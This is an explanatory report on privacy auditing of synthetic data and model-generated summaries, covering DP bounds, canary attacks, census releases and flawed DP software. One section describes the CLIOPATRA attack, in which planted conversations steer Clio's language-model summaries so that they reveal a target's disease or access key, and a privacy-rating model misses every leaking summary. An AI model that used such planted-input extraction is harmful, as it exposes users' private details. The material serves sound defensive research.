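A search of the rewritten comments for only names and numbers would have found no evidence of leakage. The test for similar meaning took people whose comments were unlike anyone else's and measured how close the nearest rewritten comment was to theirs. It separated people in the training set from those in the holdout set with an AUC of 0.93. No single test gave the highest bound for all four collections.

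Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines, in *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, report the same problem with synthetic data in general. They found an attack that worked for every dataset and generator they tried, often where widely available software on default settings had rated the generator safe. They point out that a low risk score is hard to interpret, because the generator may be safe or the measurement may be poor. Their attacks were much more successful when they targeted the most vulnerable people. An auditor who has only an existing training set and holdout set can't add specially chosen records, which they found to be a fairly severe limitation. They also cite research showing that some attacks succeed over many runs of a generator but can't be detected by a test based on a single run.

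The number of people tested also limits what an audit can prove. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each of 100 people is in the training set, and an attacker guesses all 100 correctly. An attacker who is right 97% of the time would do this about once in 20 attempts, so the auditor can be 95% confident only that the true accuracy is at least 97%, which means an ε of at least 3.5. To show with the same confidence that ε is at least 10, the attacker would need about 66,000 correct guesses in a row. An audit can therefore give a moderate lower bound on ε even when the generator leaks almost everything.

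A DP proof gives an upper bound on leakage because it covers every possible attack and every person in the data. An audit can still reveal that the software doesn't meet the proof's assumptions. If a vendor claims that ε is 1 and an audit shows that it is at least 3, the claim is very probably wrong.

When Amin and colleagues trained their language model on the financial documents with DP at ε = 10, the synthetic texts contained only 26 personal details that each belonged to one person, 15 from the training set and 11 from the holdout set. Chance could easily explain that difference, so the audit's lower bound on ε was 0, and the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 10. Haney and colleagues regard auditing and mathematical proof as complementary for this reason. A stronger attack can raise the lower bound, and a more precise analysis of the noise, like the curve that Kulynych and colleagues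 use, can lower the limit on what an attacker could achieve.

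## Text, summaries and models trained on synthetic data

A hospital that holds doctors' letters instead of a table can ask a language model to reword the letters, summarise them or write new ones in the same style. It can also train a second model on the generated text and release only that model. The hospital may count on any of these steps to protect its patients, but rewording, the simplest, may not be enough. In Amin and colleagues' audit, newspaper comments that a model had rewritten still leaked information through their meaning.

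### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic wants to know what people use its chatbot Claude for. Users tell Claude about their health and their work, so having staff read the conversations would be intrusive, and there are far too many to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which models read the conversations and staff see only descriptions of large groups of them.

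1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short answer to a question such as what the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A standard algorithm then groups neighbouring answers into clusters.
3. Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or too few conversations.
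4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again with instructions to leave out private details.
5. Another model rates how well each summary protects privacy, and Clio removes the ones that fail.

Staff can then browse the clusters. One covers requests for Claude to run a tabletop role-playing game, and another covers requests to interpret dreams. In a test on about 19,500 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

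Tamkin and colleagues did not use differential privacy (DP) in Clio because they judged it difficult to apply a formal guarantee to the free text it produces. They rely on the layers instead. Any layer can fail, but a private detail has to get past all of them to reach the staff. They also define private information broadly, so a summary fails if it could identify a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. When they checked a run on 5,000 conversations, they found less private information at each stage and none in the final clusters.

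How much protection the layers add depends on whether they fail together. Suppose each of the three steps that rely on a model's judgement misses one private detail in ten. One detail in 1,000 gets through if the misses are unrelated, but one in ten does if all three steps miss the same details. Tamkin and colleagues list such linked failures among the remaining risks. The check on 5,000 conversations can't rule out rare leaks. If one conversation in 5,000 led to a leak, a check of that size would find none about 37% of the time, while a run on a million conversations would produce about 200 leaks.

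When Anthropic's safety team uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off two of the layers, the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy rating, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts.

### What planted conversations can extract

The conversations in Anthropic's check came from ordinary users, who weren't trying to defeat the system. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested deliberate attacks in *CLIOPATRA*. They built their own copy of Clio and ran it on 1,000 real chats from the public WildChat collection, with an invented medical conversation added as the target. They repeated this for 100 targets, each mentioning a person's age, gender, symptoms and one of 47 diseases.

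The attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the target's disease. He also knows which models Clio uses and the minimum cluster size. He opens accounts and adds conversations written to land in the same cluster as the target's and to influence how the models summarise that cluster. Then he reads the summaries. The minimum cluster size doesn't stop him, because he supplies most of the cluster.

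A language model given the same known facts but no summaries guessed the right disease for 22% of the targets. The table shows the attack's results when different families of models ran Clio, both for an attacker who always guesses and for one who answers only when a summary clearly matches his target.

| Models running Clio | Right when always guessing | Targets he answers for when cautious | Share of those answers that are right |
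|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

Clio's instructions were written for the Claude models, which protected the targets best. The result of the cautious version of the attack matters more than the average success rate, for the reason Carlini, Chien and colleagues gave about membership attacks. With the Claude models, the attacker learned the diseases of 17% of the targets and knew that his answers were right.

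The attack succeeds less often as Clio processes more conversations. With the Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of exposed targets fell from 26% with 1,000 chats to 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000, though every answer the attacker gave was still right. Anthropic has run Clio on a million conversations, more than the study tried, and two exposed targets out of 100 are too few to extrapolate from.

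The study also measured how separate layers performed. Before any attack, the Claude model that summarised single conversations left the disease in 49% of its answers and the person's age in 22%. The final layer, in which a model rates the privacy of cluster summaries, did worse. Across the four model families, Annamalai and colleagues collected 163 cluster summaries from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease, and asked a model to rate them as Clio does. It flagged none of them and gave more than half of them the best possible rating, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common facts. The attacker had used age and gender to find his target.

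Clio's instructions mention names, locations and phone numbers, so one could object that an unnamed patient's disease isn't private information in Clio's sense. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Tamkin and colleagues claim much more than the protection of such details. Annamalai and colleagues also ran the attack on 100 invented programming conversations, each containing a company's name and a random 24-character access key that nobody could guess, and recovered the key in 56 of them. The conversations included a request for the key to appear exactly as written, which probably helped it survive the first summary.

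Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the attack. Anthropic commented on its feasibility, acknowledged the general risk, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In August 2026 it began letting outside researchers run studies with the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and published some of the resulting summaries. An outside team that audited the pilot could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues answer that the audit did not consider outsiders who plant conversations, so users' main protection against this attack is the difficulty of planting enough of them. The two findings are compatible, because someone who can only read the summaries is a much weaker attacker than someone who can also plant conversations.

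OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT sorted conversations into fixed categories and published only totals for at least 100 users, so it contains no free text that could reveal someone's disease. An attacker could still add his own accounts to a category until it reached the minimum, though Annamalai and colleagues only outlined this attack and didn't try it.

### Summaries with differential privacy

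*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google, describes a system that produces summaries similar to Clio's with a DP guarantee, which Clio's makers had considered too difficult. The system keeps Clio's overall structure but replaces the steps that rely on a model's judgment. Kairouz worked on both Urania and the attack on Clio.

1. As in Clio, a model summarises each conversation and another turns the summary into an embedding.
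2. A clustering algorithm with DP chooses the centres of the clusters, and each conversation joins the nearest centre.
3. Urania counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise, and skips the cluster if the noisy count is too low.
4. For a sample of conversations in each cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts how often each keyword occurs, adds noise, and keeps the most frequent.
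5. A language model writes the cluster's summary from those keywords alone.

The model in the last step receives no conversations, so its output can't reveal more about them than the noisy results of the earlier steps do. The keyword list must not leak private information either, so Liu and colleagues built it with DP or from public conversations.

This guarantee holds for a conversation even if an attacker wrote all the others, because DP limits the effect of any one conversation whatever the rest contain. Clio's minimum cluster size, by contrast, protects a user only if the other members of the cluster are real people who aren't working together.

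The differential privacy guarantee makes the summaries less detailed. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified Clio on a million public chats (the LMSYS collection) and measured how many of the topics in the simplified Clio's summaries also appeared in Urania's. Urania's ε is the sum of the ε used by each step, which here includes 1 for counting cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list.

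| Name of the setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topics preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |
| No noise | – | – | – | 91% |

Even the "high privacy" setting allows one conversation to multiply the probability of an output by up to e^5, or about 148, and it loses almost all the topics. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to about 300 at the strongest, because noisy clustering places many centres where there are no conversations.

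Urania looks better on other measures. A language model asked to choose between the two systems' summaries preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. This is weak evidence of quality, because a language model that scored the summaries separately gave both systems less than 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues also give examples in which the private summary misses the conversation's topic. In one, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio put the conversation under Russian language support, but Urania put it under AI-powered applications and open-source technology. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would penalize such errors more than a language model does.

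Urania's usefulness therefore depends on the question. Noisy counts could be enough for an analyst who wants to know how popular programming is. But Anthropic built Clio largely to find uses and abuses that nobody had thought to look for, and a fixed list of keywords is poorly suited to finding them.

Liu and colleagues also tested leakage by hiding one sensitive conversation among 99 others in half of 200 runs, then trying to detect it from how closely any summary resembled it. The attack's AUC was 0.58 against the simplified Clio and 0.53 against Urania with ε = 21. With 200 runs, an AUC typically varies by about 0.04 by chance, so this test barely distinguishes the two systems.

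The attack with planted conversations distinguishes them much better. Annamalai and colleagues ran it against a deliberately easy-to-attack version of Urania that used the list of possible diseases as its keywords. The table shows the share of the attacker's confident answers that were right.

| Models | Clio | Urania, ε = 50 | Urania, ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 51% |
| Gemma | 100% | 71% | 15% |
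| LLaMA | 100% | 58% | 35% |
| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |

At ε = 25, at least about half of his answers were wrong in every case, because noise sometimes puts a disease in the summary that nobody in the cluster has, and the attacker can't tell which answers to trust. The formal guarantee explains almost none of this protection. An ε of 25 allows a factor of about 72 billion, so a better attack might get much closer to certainty without violating the guarantee. In Giomi and colleagues' test on census records with an ε of 28, the noise also reduced the measured risk far more than the bound guarantees. Urania would need a smaller ε to ensure protection whichever attack someone tries, and at such an ε it currently preserves few topics.

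Urania's privacy unit is one conversation, so the stated ε is too low for someone who has discussed an illness with the chatbot in several conversations. Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work.

### Text written by a model trained on private documents

Another approach is to fine-tune a language model on private documents and publish new documents that it writes. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, which may already contain other people's data. The published text can leak private information without repeating any recognisable passage.

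Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Canary's Echo* using canaries, records that auditors write and plant in the training data to see whether they can detect them afterwards. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model, on about 43,000 excerpts from film reviews and, in a separate experiment, on 120,000 news articles. For each model, they prepared 1,000 canaries and planted about half, usually in 12 or 16 copies each. They then had the model generate as many new texts as there were originals.

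The attacker sees only the synthetic texts and uses the frequency of each pair of neighbouring words to estimate how probable each canary is. He then compares this estimate with those from four models of his own, trained with and without that canary. On canaries taken from real reviews and articles, the attack had an AUC of 0.74 for the film reviews and 0.68 for the news. An attacker who could query the model itself had AUCs of 0.91 and 0.99, respectively.

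Looking for synthetic texts that resembled the canary worked much worse, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.60, because the model copied hardly anything. In one experiment on the film reviews, the researchers searched roughly 685,000 words of synthetic text for pieces of 50-word canaries.

| Length of sequence | Found on average if the canary was in the training data | Found if it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
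| 2 words | 29.6 | 28.0 |
| 4 words | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 8 words | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The word-pair attack had an AUC of 0.76 in this setting and, at a false positive rate of 1%, found 7% of the planted canaries, even though a search of the output for copied sentences would have found nothing. Training on a text makes many ordinary word pairs slightly more common in the output, and the attack adds up those small changes, much as linear reconstruction combines many slightly wrong counts from a table.

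Meeus and colleagues also found that the stranger a canary's wording, the easier it was to detect for an attacker with access to the model. Beyond a certain point, however, stranger wording made the canary harder to detect from the synthetic text, until the attack did no better than guessing. This differs from the results on tables. A table generator that has learned a rare diagnosis code will sometimes output it, but a language model asked for film reviews writes ordinary ones and is unlikely to reproduce gibberish it has memorised.

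A more recent audit shows that unusual text is less safe than this suggests. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 model on about 466,000 public emails from the energy company Enron. They added ten copies each of 3,000 canary emails to the training data and kept another 3,000 out for comparison. The fine-tuned model then wrote 100,000 new emails. The attacker fine-tuned a second copy of Gemma on these new emails, rather than counting word pairs, and checked which canaries that copy assigned a higher probability than the original Gemma did. The next table gives the share of planted emails that each attack found at a false positive rate of 1%.

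| Planted emails | Counting word pairs | Training a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Real Enron emails | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Invented emails with ordinary wording | 1.2% | 17.2% |
| Invented emails with very odd wording | 1.5% | 32.7% |
| Random word fragments | 1.3% | 2.4% |

Attacking with word pairs worked little better than guessing here, partly because this attacker had only one set of synthetic emails and no comparison models. The second model found many more emails, and found the oddly worded ones most easily. Only complete gibberish stayed nearly undetectable. Strange text had therefore seemed safe mostly because the earlier attack was limited, at least for the kinds of strangeness that a real person's writing might show. The second model could also complete the endings of significantly more planted emails than emails kept out of training, so some of the original wording had reached it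 through the synthetic emails.

Ten copies is a lot, however, and with three copies of each canary, the second model found at most 2.8% of them at the same false positive rate. People whose details recur would be most exposed, such as a patient whose history doctors paste from one letter into the next. Keeping the fine-tuned model secret helped. In both studies, attackers did much better with the model than with its output alone, and Meeus and colleagues estimate that a text needs 8 to 16 times as many copies to be as detectable from the output as from the model.

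Mitchell and colleagues also trained a smaller Gemma model with DP-SGD, which limits each record's influence on training and adds noise, and attacked the model itself. Each canary appeared once. They added so little noise that the formal guarantee was empty. Under it, telling whether an email was in the training data could be as easy as telling apart two bell curves with centres 9,300 standard deviations apart. Even so, the noise reduced detection of most kinds of canary to below the level the researchers consider worrying. With noise, the model needed about 2,700 training steps to reach the quality it had reached in about 1,200 without it. By then, the only canaries detected above the worrying level were emails that a language model had written from scratch.

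### Whether dataset distillation gives "privacy for free"

Instead of releasing synthetic data, an organisation can release only a model trained on it. Researchers have debated this approach mostly for images, and the best-known dispute is about dataset distillation, also called dataset condensation. Distillation adjusts the pixels of a small set of images until a network trained on them behaves much like one trained on the full dataset. Its original purpose was to make training faster.

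Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022), in *Privacy for Free: How does Dataset Condensation Help Privacy?*, argued that dataset condensation also protects the people in the data. (The paper is unrelated to the one by Wang, Fienberg and Smola with the same main title.) They proved for simple networks that when n real images are condensed into m synthetic ones, a single real image can change the distribution of the resulting models only by an amount proportional to m/n. They then extended the result to more complex networks. They also ran membership attacks on models trained on the condensed images and reported that the images protected the originals. The paper won an award at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

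Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022) replied a few months later in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* that both the proof and the experiments had major flaws. The experiments gave no statistically significant evidence that distillation protected privacy better than a naive baseline. Earlier work using DP-SGD had already achieved higher accuracy and a lower attack success rate, with a proof of privacy.

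Even a correct bound proportional to m/n would be weak, because training on m real images picked at random would also satisfy it. Lin, Sekar and Fanti made this point about their own guarantee for GANs.

### Image classifiers tested on the most vulnerable records

Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, ran the comparison that the dispute lacked, covering dataset distillation and three other methods. They gave wrong labels to 500 of the 50,000 small photographs in CIFAR-10, such as labelling a cat as a truck. A network can learn a wrong label only by memorising that picture, so these photographs stand in for the most vulnerable people in a dataset. For each method they trained 32 classifiers, each with about half of the 500, and attacked only the finished classifiers. The table gives the share of mislabelled training pictures that the attack found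 at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Training method | Accuracy | Vulnerable pictures found | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All real images, no protection | 94.8% | 100% | 1× |
| Coreset selection | 92.6% | 72.9% | 2.9× |
| Data-free distillation | 92.1% | 43.4% | 2.9× |
| Images from a diffusion model | 82.6% | 12.7% | 385× |
| Dataset distillation, starting from outside images | 80.4% | 0.18% | 40× |
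| DP-SGD, tuned for accuracy | 90.4% | 9.3% | 1.9× |
| DP-SGD, tuned for privacy | 83.3% | 0.40% | 0.4× |

Coreset selection trains on a subset of the real images, here 20,000, so it unsurprisingly exposes the people whose images it keeps and protects only those it leaves out. The version in the table picks images that the network keeps forgetting during training. These included 74% of the mislabelled images, compared with the 40% that random selection would have included. Some ordinary pictures that were safe in the full dataset also became easy to detect once they were in the subset.

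In data-free distillation, a network called the teacher trains on the private images. A generator then creates synthetic images to which the teacher responds as it does to real data, and a second network, the student, learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on them. The student never sees a private image, and the synthetic images look nothing like the originals. The student still learned what the teacher had memorised. One synthetic image looked little like a mislabelled photograph, but the teacher's outputs for the two were almost identical (a correlation of nearly 0.999). Some earlier work, including Dong, Zhao and Lyu's, had based its argument for privacy partly on visual difference.

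For the diffusion method, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, on the private photographs. They then used each photograph as the starting point for a new image and kept its label. When they instead generated images from text descriptions alone, the attack did little better than guessing. But the test pictures were unusual only in their labels. If somebody had labelled a picture of a cat as a truck, an image generated from a text description of a truck wouldn't show the cat. The result shows that the method doesn't pass on wrong labels, but it is weaker evidence that the method would protect someone whose face is unusual.

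The attack's success against dataset distillation depended heavily on the starting images. Zhao and Zhang tried four methods that started, as is common practice, from randomly chosen private photographs. Against the two simpler ones, the attack found about 18% of the vulnerable pictures, nearly all of which were starting photographs. With one of the methods, it identified 89% of the mislabelled pictures used as starting points and 0.16% of the others.

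The attack on the classifier mostly failed for the other two methods, which leaked only 1.3% and 1.5% by this measure. But some of their distilled images looked almost exactly like the private photographs they had started from, so anyone who saw them would recognise the originals. A low score on a membership attack is therefore incomplete evidence of privacy, as is a good similarity score for a table.

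Starting distillation from other people's images removed both problems, and the table shows that version. It left fewer pictures vulnerable to the attack than either DP-SGD model did, which seems to conflict with Zhao and Zhang's conclusion that none of the methods offers a better trade-off than DP-SGD. But its 0.18% is only slightly lower than the DP-SGD model's 0.40%, and the DP-SGD model was almost three points more accurate and took about a hundredth of the time to train. Both percentages come from the same attack, so the comparison doesn't depend on DP-SGD's proof. DP-SGD also limits what other attacks could find, by an amount that depends on its ε, while distillation has no such limit.

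Many developers add synthetic images to real ones rather than replacing them. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) found in *When T2I Synthetic Data Backfires* that this can worsen privacy for the people whose images remain. They trained a classifier on photographs in 100 categories, adding four Stable Diffusion images for every real one. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a membership attack identified 21.2% of the real training images, compared with 12% when the classifier had trained on real images alone. Generated images differ slightly but consistently from photographs, so when they dominate the training set, the photographs become unusual and the network has to memorise them more.

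Li and colleagues also considered a dishonest supplier of synthetic images who deliberately widens this difference for one category. In a test on celebrities' faces, giving the synthetic faces a rare but natural-looking attribute raised the share of real faces that the attack found from 4% to 26%. The resulting classifier was more accurate than one trained only on real faces, so a customer checking its performance would have no reason to be suspicious.

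## What the guarantee costs and whether it is delivered

Differential privacy (DP) has held up better than the alternatives against most of the attacks described so far, but it reduces accuracy and, for neural generators, increases computing time. MOSTLY AI measured both effects on a US census table of 48,842 people and 15 columns. Without DP, training a generator took about 3 minutes, and the synthetic table scored 98.1% on the company's measure of accuracy. With DP at ε = 2.51, training took 12 minutes and the score fell to 96.2%, which doubled the shortfall from a perfect score from 1.9 points to 3.8.

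The company then trained 30 generators with different DP settings. Accuracy dropped when ε was below 1. At large ε it levelled off below the accuracy of ordinary training, probably because DP-SGD still shortens the gradients of unusual rows even when it adds hardly any noise.

MOSTLY AI also stopped an ordinary training run after four passes through the data. The resulting generator roughly matched the DP one on accuracy and on the company's privacy measures, and it trained in 18 seconds, a fortieth of the DP generator's time. This is a fair challenge to using DP only to get a better score on privacy tests. But tables that passed such tests still exposed outliers, and no guarantee limits what a better attack might learn from the generator trained without DP.

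Generators that only add noise to counts run much faster. In *What do you want from theory alone?* (Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2024), one version of PrivBayes took 6.7 seconds to produce a synthetic table from 11 columns of census data, and another took 39 seconds. However, these generators must know the range of each numerical column before they can divide it into bands. In the tests of *The Importance of Being Discrete* (2025), finding the ranges with DP made the synthetic data 2.5% to 8% less useful on average.

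### Why small groups lose the most

As in the smoking example, noise distorts small counts most. If a hospital splits ε = 1 evenly among 20 tables of counts, each count gets Laplace noise with a scale of 40. The average error is then 40 patients, which is 2% of a group of 2,000 but 80% of a group of 50.

Correcting impossible values can add to the problem. A count can't be negative, so a simple generator sets negative results to zero. This removes many of the downward errors but leaves the upward ones, so a category with no real patients gains 20 on average. Thirty empty categories would gain about 600 invented patients, who take the place of others if the size of the table is fixed. Better methods fit one distribution to all the counts together, which reduces these errors but can't remove them.

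Neural generators trained with DP-SGD also have trouble learning about small groups. DP-SGD caps each patient's influence and adds noise, so 50 patients with a rare disease can together move the parameters only a fortieth as far as 2,000 patients can, while the noise is the same for both groups. Patients with the rare disease are also more likely to have gradients long enough for the cap to shorten.

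The California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy* reports that users of the early DP versions of the 2020 US census found significant distortions in counts for small areas and in figures on race and ethnicity. The Census Bureau responded by setting an accuracy target for areas with at least 500 people. The share of the largest racial or ethnic group should be within 5 percentage points of the original figure at least 95% of the time. In a town of 500, that permits an error of 25 people. The target covers only the largest group, so it sets no error limit for a minority of 25 people in the same town.

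### Drawing conclusions from noisy data

A researcher who treats DP synthetic rows as real ones will be far too confident in her results. Suppose 20% of 1,000 patients smoke, and the hospital uses the noise just described, which typically shifts the published share of smokers by about 5 percentage points. If the hospital then samples 100,000 synthetic rows, the researcher's usual calculation gives a margin of error of ±0.25 points, but the true margin is about ±10. Sampling more synthetic rows would shrink her calculated margin without reducing the real error.

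She can correct for this if she knows the scale of the noise the hospital added. The hospital can safely tell her, because the guarantee doesn't depend on keeping the scale secret. The correction is easy for a single count but much harder for a study that relates ten columns to one another, using rows from a model fitted to hundreds of noisy counts.

Rubin's practice of publishing several tables doesn't solve the problem by itself. Tables sampled from one DP generator share the same noise, so analysts can't estimate that noise from the differences between the tables. The hospital could fit a separate generator for each table, but it would have to divide ε among the generators, and each table would be noisier.

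### Losses in text

Text loses more quality under DP than the census table did. *SYNBENCH* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways to generate text with DP on nine collections of medical, financial and legal documents. One method fine-tunes a language model with DP-SGD, another trains a diffusion model for text, and a third is a version of Private Evolution. The fourth, EPSVec, compares a language model's internal activations on private documents with its activations on its own writing, adds noise to the difference once, and uses the result to steer the model as it writes.

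For each of the four methods, the researchers trained classifiers on the synthetic text and tested them on real documents. For each medical collection, the table gives the highest score any method reached with the classifier that did best when trained on real text. Scores run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed and wrong labels.

| Documents | Always giving the most common label | Real text | Synthetic, no DP | Synthetic, ε = 4 | Synthetic, ε = 0.5 |
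|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer research papers | 9.1 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 30.6 | 27.6 |
| Posts about drug side effects | 41.8 | 82.1 | 71.3 | 61.3 | 43.4 |
| Discharge summaries, obesity and related illnesses | 53.2 | 87.4 | 75.5 | 65.6 | 59.0 |
| Discharge summaries, diagnosis groups | 52.5 | 76.3 | 70.7 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

A hospital that had to choose one method in advance would usually do worse than the best results, because no method was best in every test. On a collection of asylum cases, no method with DP did significantly better than always giving the most common label. Using a larger ε, which weakens the privacy guarantee, didn't reliably help, and neither did using a larger language model.

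Some of the loss is not due to DP, since synthetic text generated without it also fell short of real text. The collections were also small, at 620 to about 10,300 documents. Ponomareva and colleagues say that fine-tuning with DP gives the best synthetic text if there is enough original data and computing power, so a company with millions of documents could expect better results. *Generating Synthetic Data with Formal Privacy Guarantees* (Schlegel, Bharath and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also found marked losses at ε of 4 or less when it tested four methods on five specialised datasets. Its researchers warn that results on general text overstate how well the methods work in fields such as medicine.

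### The ε of real releases

Organisations that publish DP data have mostly responded to these losses by choosing a large ε. In February 2024 Israel's Ministry of Health published synthetic records of the country's live births in 2014, based on its national registry. Hod and Canetti, who designed the release with the ministry, report an ε of 9.98 with δ = 0 in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (2024). The guarantee covers that year's mothers and newborns.

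The published tables from the 2020 US census also come from synthetic data. The Census Bureau's software adds noise to counts, then builds an artificial record for every person and housing unit to fit the noisy counts. The Bureau's first four test versions used an ε of 4.0 for the data on people. After more than 600 experimental runs, the Bureau raised it to 10.3 to meet its accuracy targets (Census Bureau, *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets*, 2021). Two months later it settled on 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units, or 19.61 in total (Census Bureau, 2021).

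The table shows what each value would permit in the worst case if δ is small enough to ignore. The last column is for an attacker who starts out 1% sure of some fact about a person.

| Release | ε | Largest change in a probability | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census, people, early tests | 4.0 | 55 times | 36% |
| US census, people, April 2021 test | 10.3 | 30,000 times | 99.7% |
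| US census, people, final | 17.14 | 28 million times | 99.9996% |
| Israeli births | 9.98 | 22,000 times | 99.5% |

Steven Ruggles, a demographer at the University of Minnesota who had criticised earlier versions as inaccurate, said that the inventors of differential privacy "regard such a high epsilon as pointless", News Center Maine reported. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) more cautiously concludes that the protection people actually get at such values is "harder to know", which is a better description. Kulynych and colleagues showed that the usual conversion from ε greatly overstates the worst case for noise of this kind, though the corrected worst case was still large.

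The noisy tables also compare favourably with those from earlier censuses. According to the Census Bureau's *Protecting the Confidentiality of the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2021), the key to reconstructing people's records is the exact counts that earlier censuses gave for every block, an area with about 49 people on average. The 2020 tables still give some exact figures, including each state's population and the number of housing units in each block, and ε doesn't cover these.

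The total of 19.61 applies only to the data for redrawing electoral districts. The Bureau has since published other tables from the same census, and its *New Papers, Code, and Findings for 2020 Census Data Products* explains that the overall worst-case privacy loss depends on the combined budgets of all the releases. The Bureau tracks this combined budget in ρ, the measure used earlier for Rubin's method.

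Outsiders cannot do these calculations unless a release includes its ε. The UN's migration agency, IOM, publishes DP synthetic data, developed with Microsoft, about victims of human trafficking. IOM's *Counter Trafficking Data Collaborative (CTDC)* offers a dataset based on more than 206,000 people from 190 countries. Microsoft describes another that links over 17,000 victims to more than 37,000 perpetrators. A published ε for either is hard to find. Protection also depends on the privacy unit. If that were one victim's record, the guarantee for a perpetrator whom five victims describe would hold only at five times the stated ε.

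### Software that breaks the guarantee

A privacy proof covers an algorithm, not the software that implements it. Annamalai and colleagues audited six programs based on three DP generators that did well in a 2018 NIST competition. For each test they chose two neighbouring datasets, trained 10,000 generators on them, and measured how well an attacker could tell which dataset a generator came from. If the attacker does better than the stated ε allows, the program does not provide the guarantee.

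Four of the six programs had the flaw that Stadler and colleagues found. They read the range or categories of each column directly from the private data, so an outlier can change them. An attacker who saw only the synthetic table could tell whether the target was in the private data with an AUC of at least 0.95.

*Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy* (2025) describes near-perfect attacks of this kind on tables made with an ε of 1 for the generator and another ε of 1 for dividing columns into bands. The simplest remedy is to take the ranges from a public codebook, such as 0 to 120 for age. Where no codebook exists, the software can find the ranges with DP, with the loss of usefulness given above. In *The Importance of Being Discrete*, finding the ranges with DP made common attacks no better than guessing, even for the most exposed records.

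The other flaws were more varied. One program reused the same random seed, so its noise was identical every time and hid nothing. Another, a GAN that the competition's experts had inspected and approved, used the exact number of records to decide when to stop training. With a batch size of 1 and a claimed ε of 0.1, the audit measured an ε of 35.8, using a method that extrapolates from the shape of normally distributed noise. Three months after the researchers reported the problems, one maker had added a warning to its software, and another program's latest version still had both of its flaws.

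PATE-GAN, which trains separate "teacher" networks on separate groups of patients, has had problems too. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (2024) lists 11 in four public versions. They are in how the software handles noise, tracks the total ε, reads column ranges and divides the data among the teachers. Problems with dividing the data are serious because the guarantee assumes that each patient can influence only one teacher.

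Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, developed a faster check that looks inside the program. They run the program on one dataset and record the output of every step that adds noise. They then run it on a neighbouring dataset and force each of those steps to return the recorded output. Anything that still differs between the two runs depends on the private data in a way the guarantee doesn't cover. They also measure how much the input to each noisy step changed and compare that with the sensitivity the code assumes.

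They found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries. Some were severe. In one setting, a version of PrivBayes calculated a noise scale of zero and added no noise. MOSTLY AI's engine applied two noisy steps to the same numerical column, each using the full ε, but counted only one, so the true privacy loss could be twice the reported figure. It is unclear whether this affected the ε of 2.51 in the company's own census test. Other violations were slight. Opacus, the library that MOSTLY AI uses for DP-SGD, scaled its training steps by the exact number of records, which matters mainly for small datasets. Somebody had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier.

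The same algorithm can be implemented correctly in one library and incorrectly in another. AIM, the method that chooses counts in rounds, passed in three libraries and failed in a fourth, which read the column ranges from the data. So a customer whose vendor uses AIM also needs to know which implementation it uses.

### Why a clean audit isn't proof

An audit can refute a DP claim but can't prove it, partly because a flaw may appear only with a dataset or setting that nobody tried. In the audit, the flawed GAN violated its privacy guarantee only at unusual settings. Cebere and colleagues note this limit in their own audit. They also stopped at the first flaw they found in each program, so those programs may have others.

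A program can also pass an audit because the attacker is weak. The next table shows the ε that Annamalai and colleagues measured for three programs with a claimed ε of 4. They used small, specially built datasets that avoid the problem with column ranges.

| Program | Attacker sees only the synthetic table | Attacker has more access |
|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes (Hazy) | 2.64 | 3.23 |
| MST (SmartNoise) | 0.00 | 3.10 |
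| GAN from the competition | 0.00 | 3.02 |

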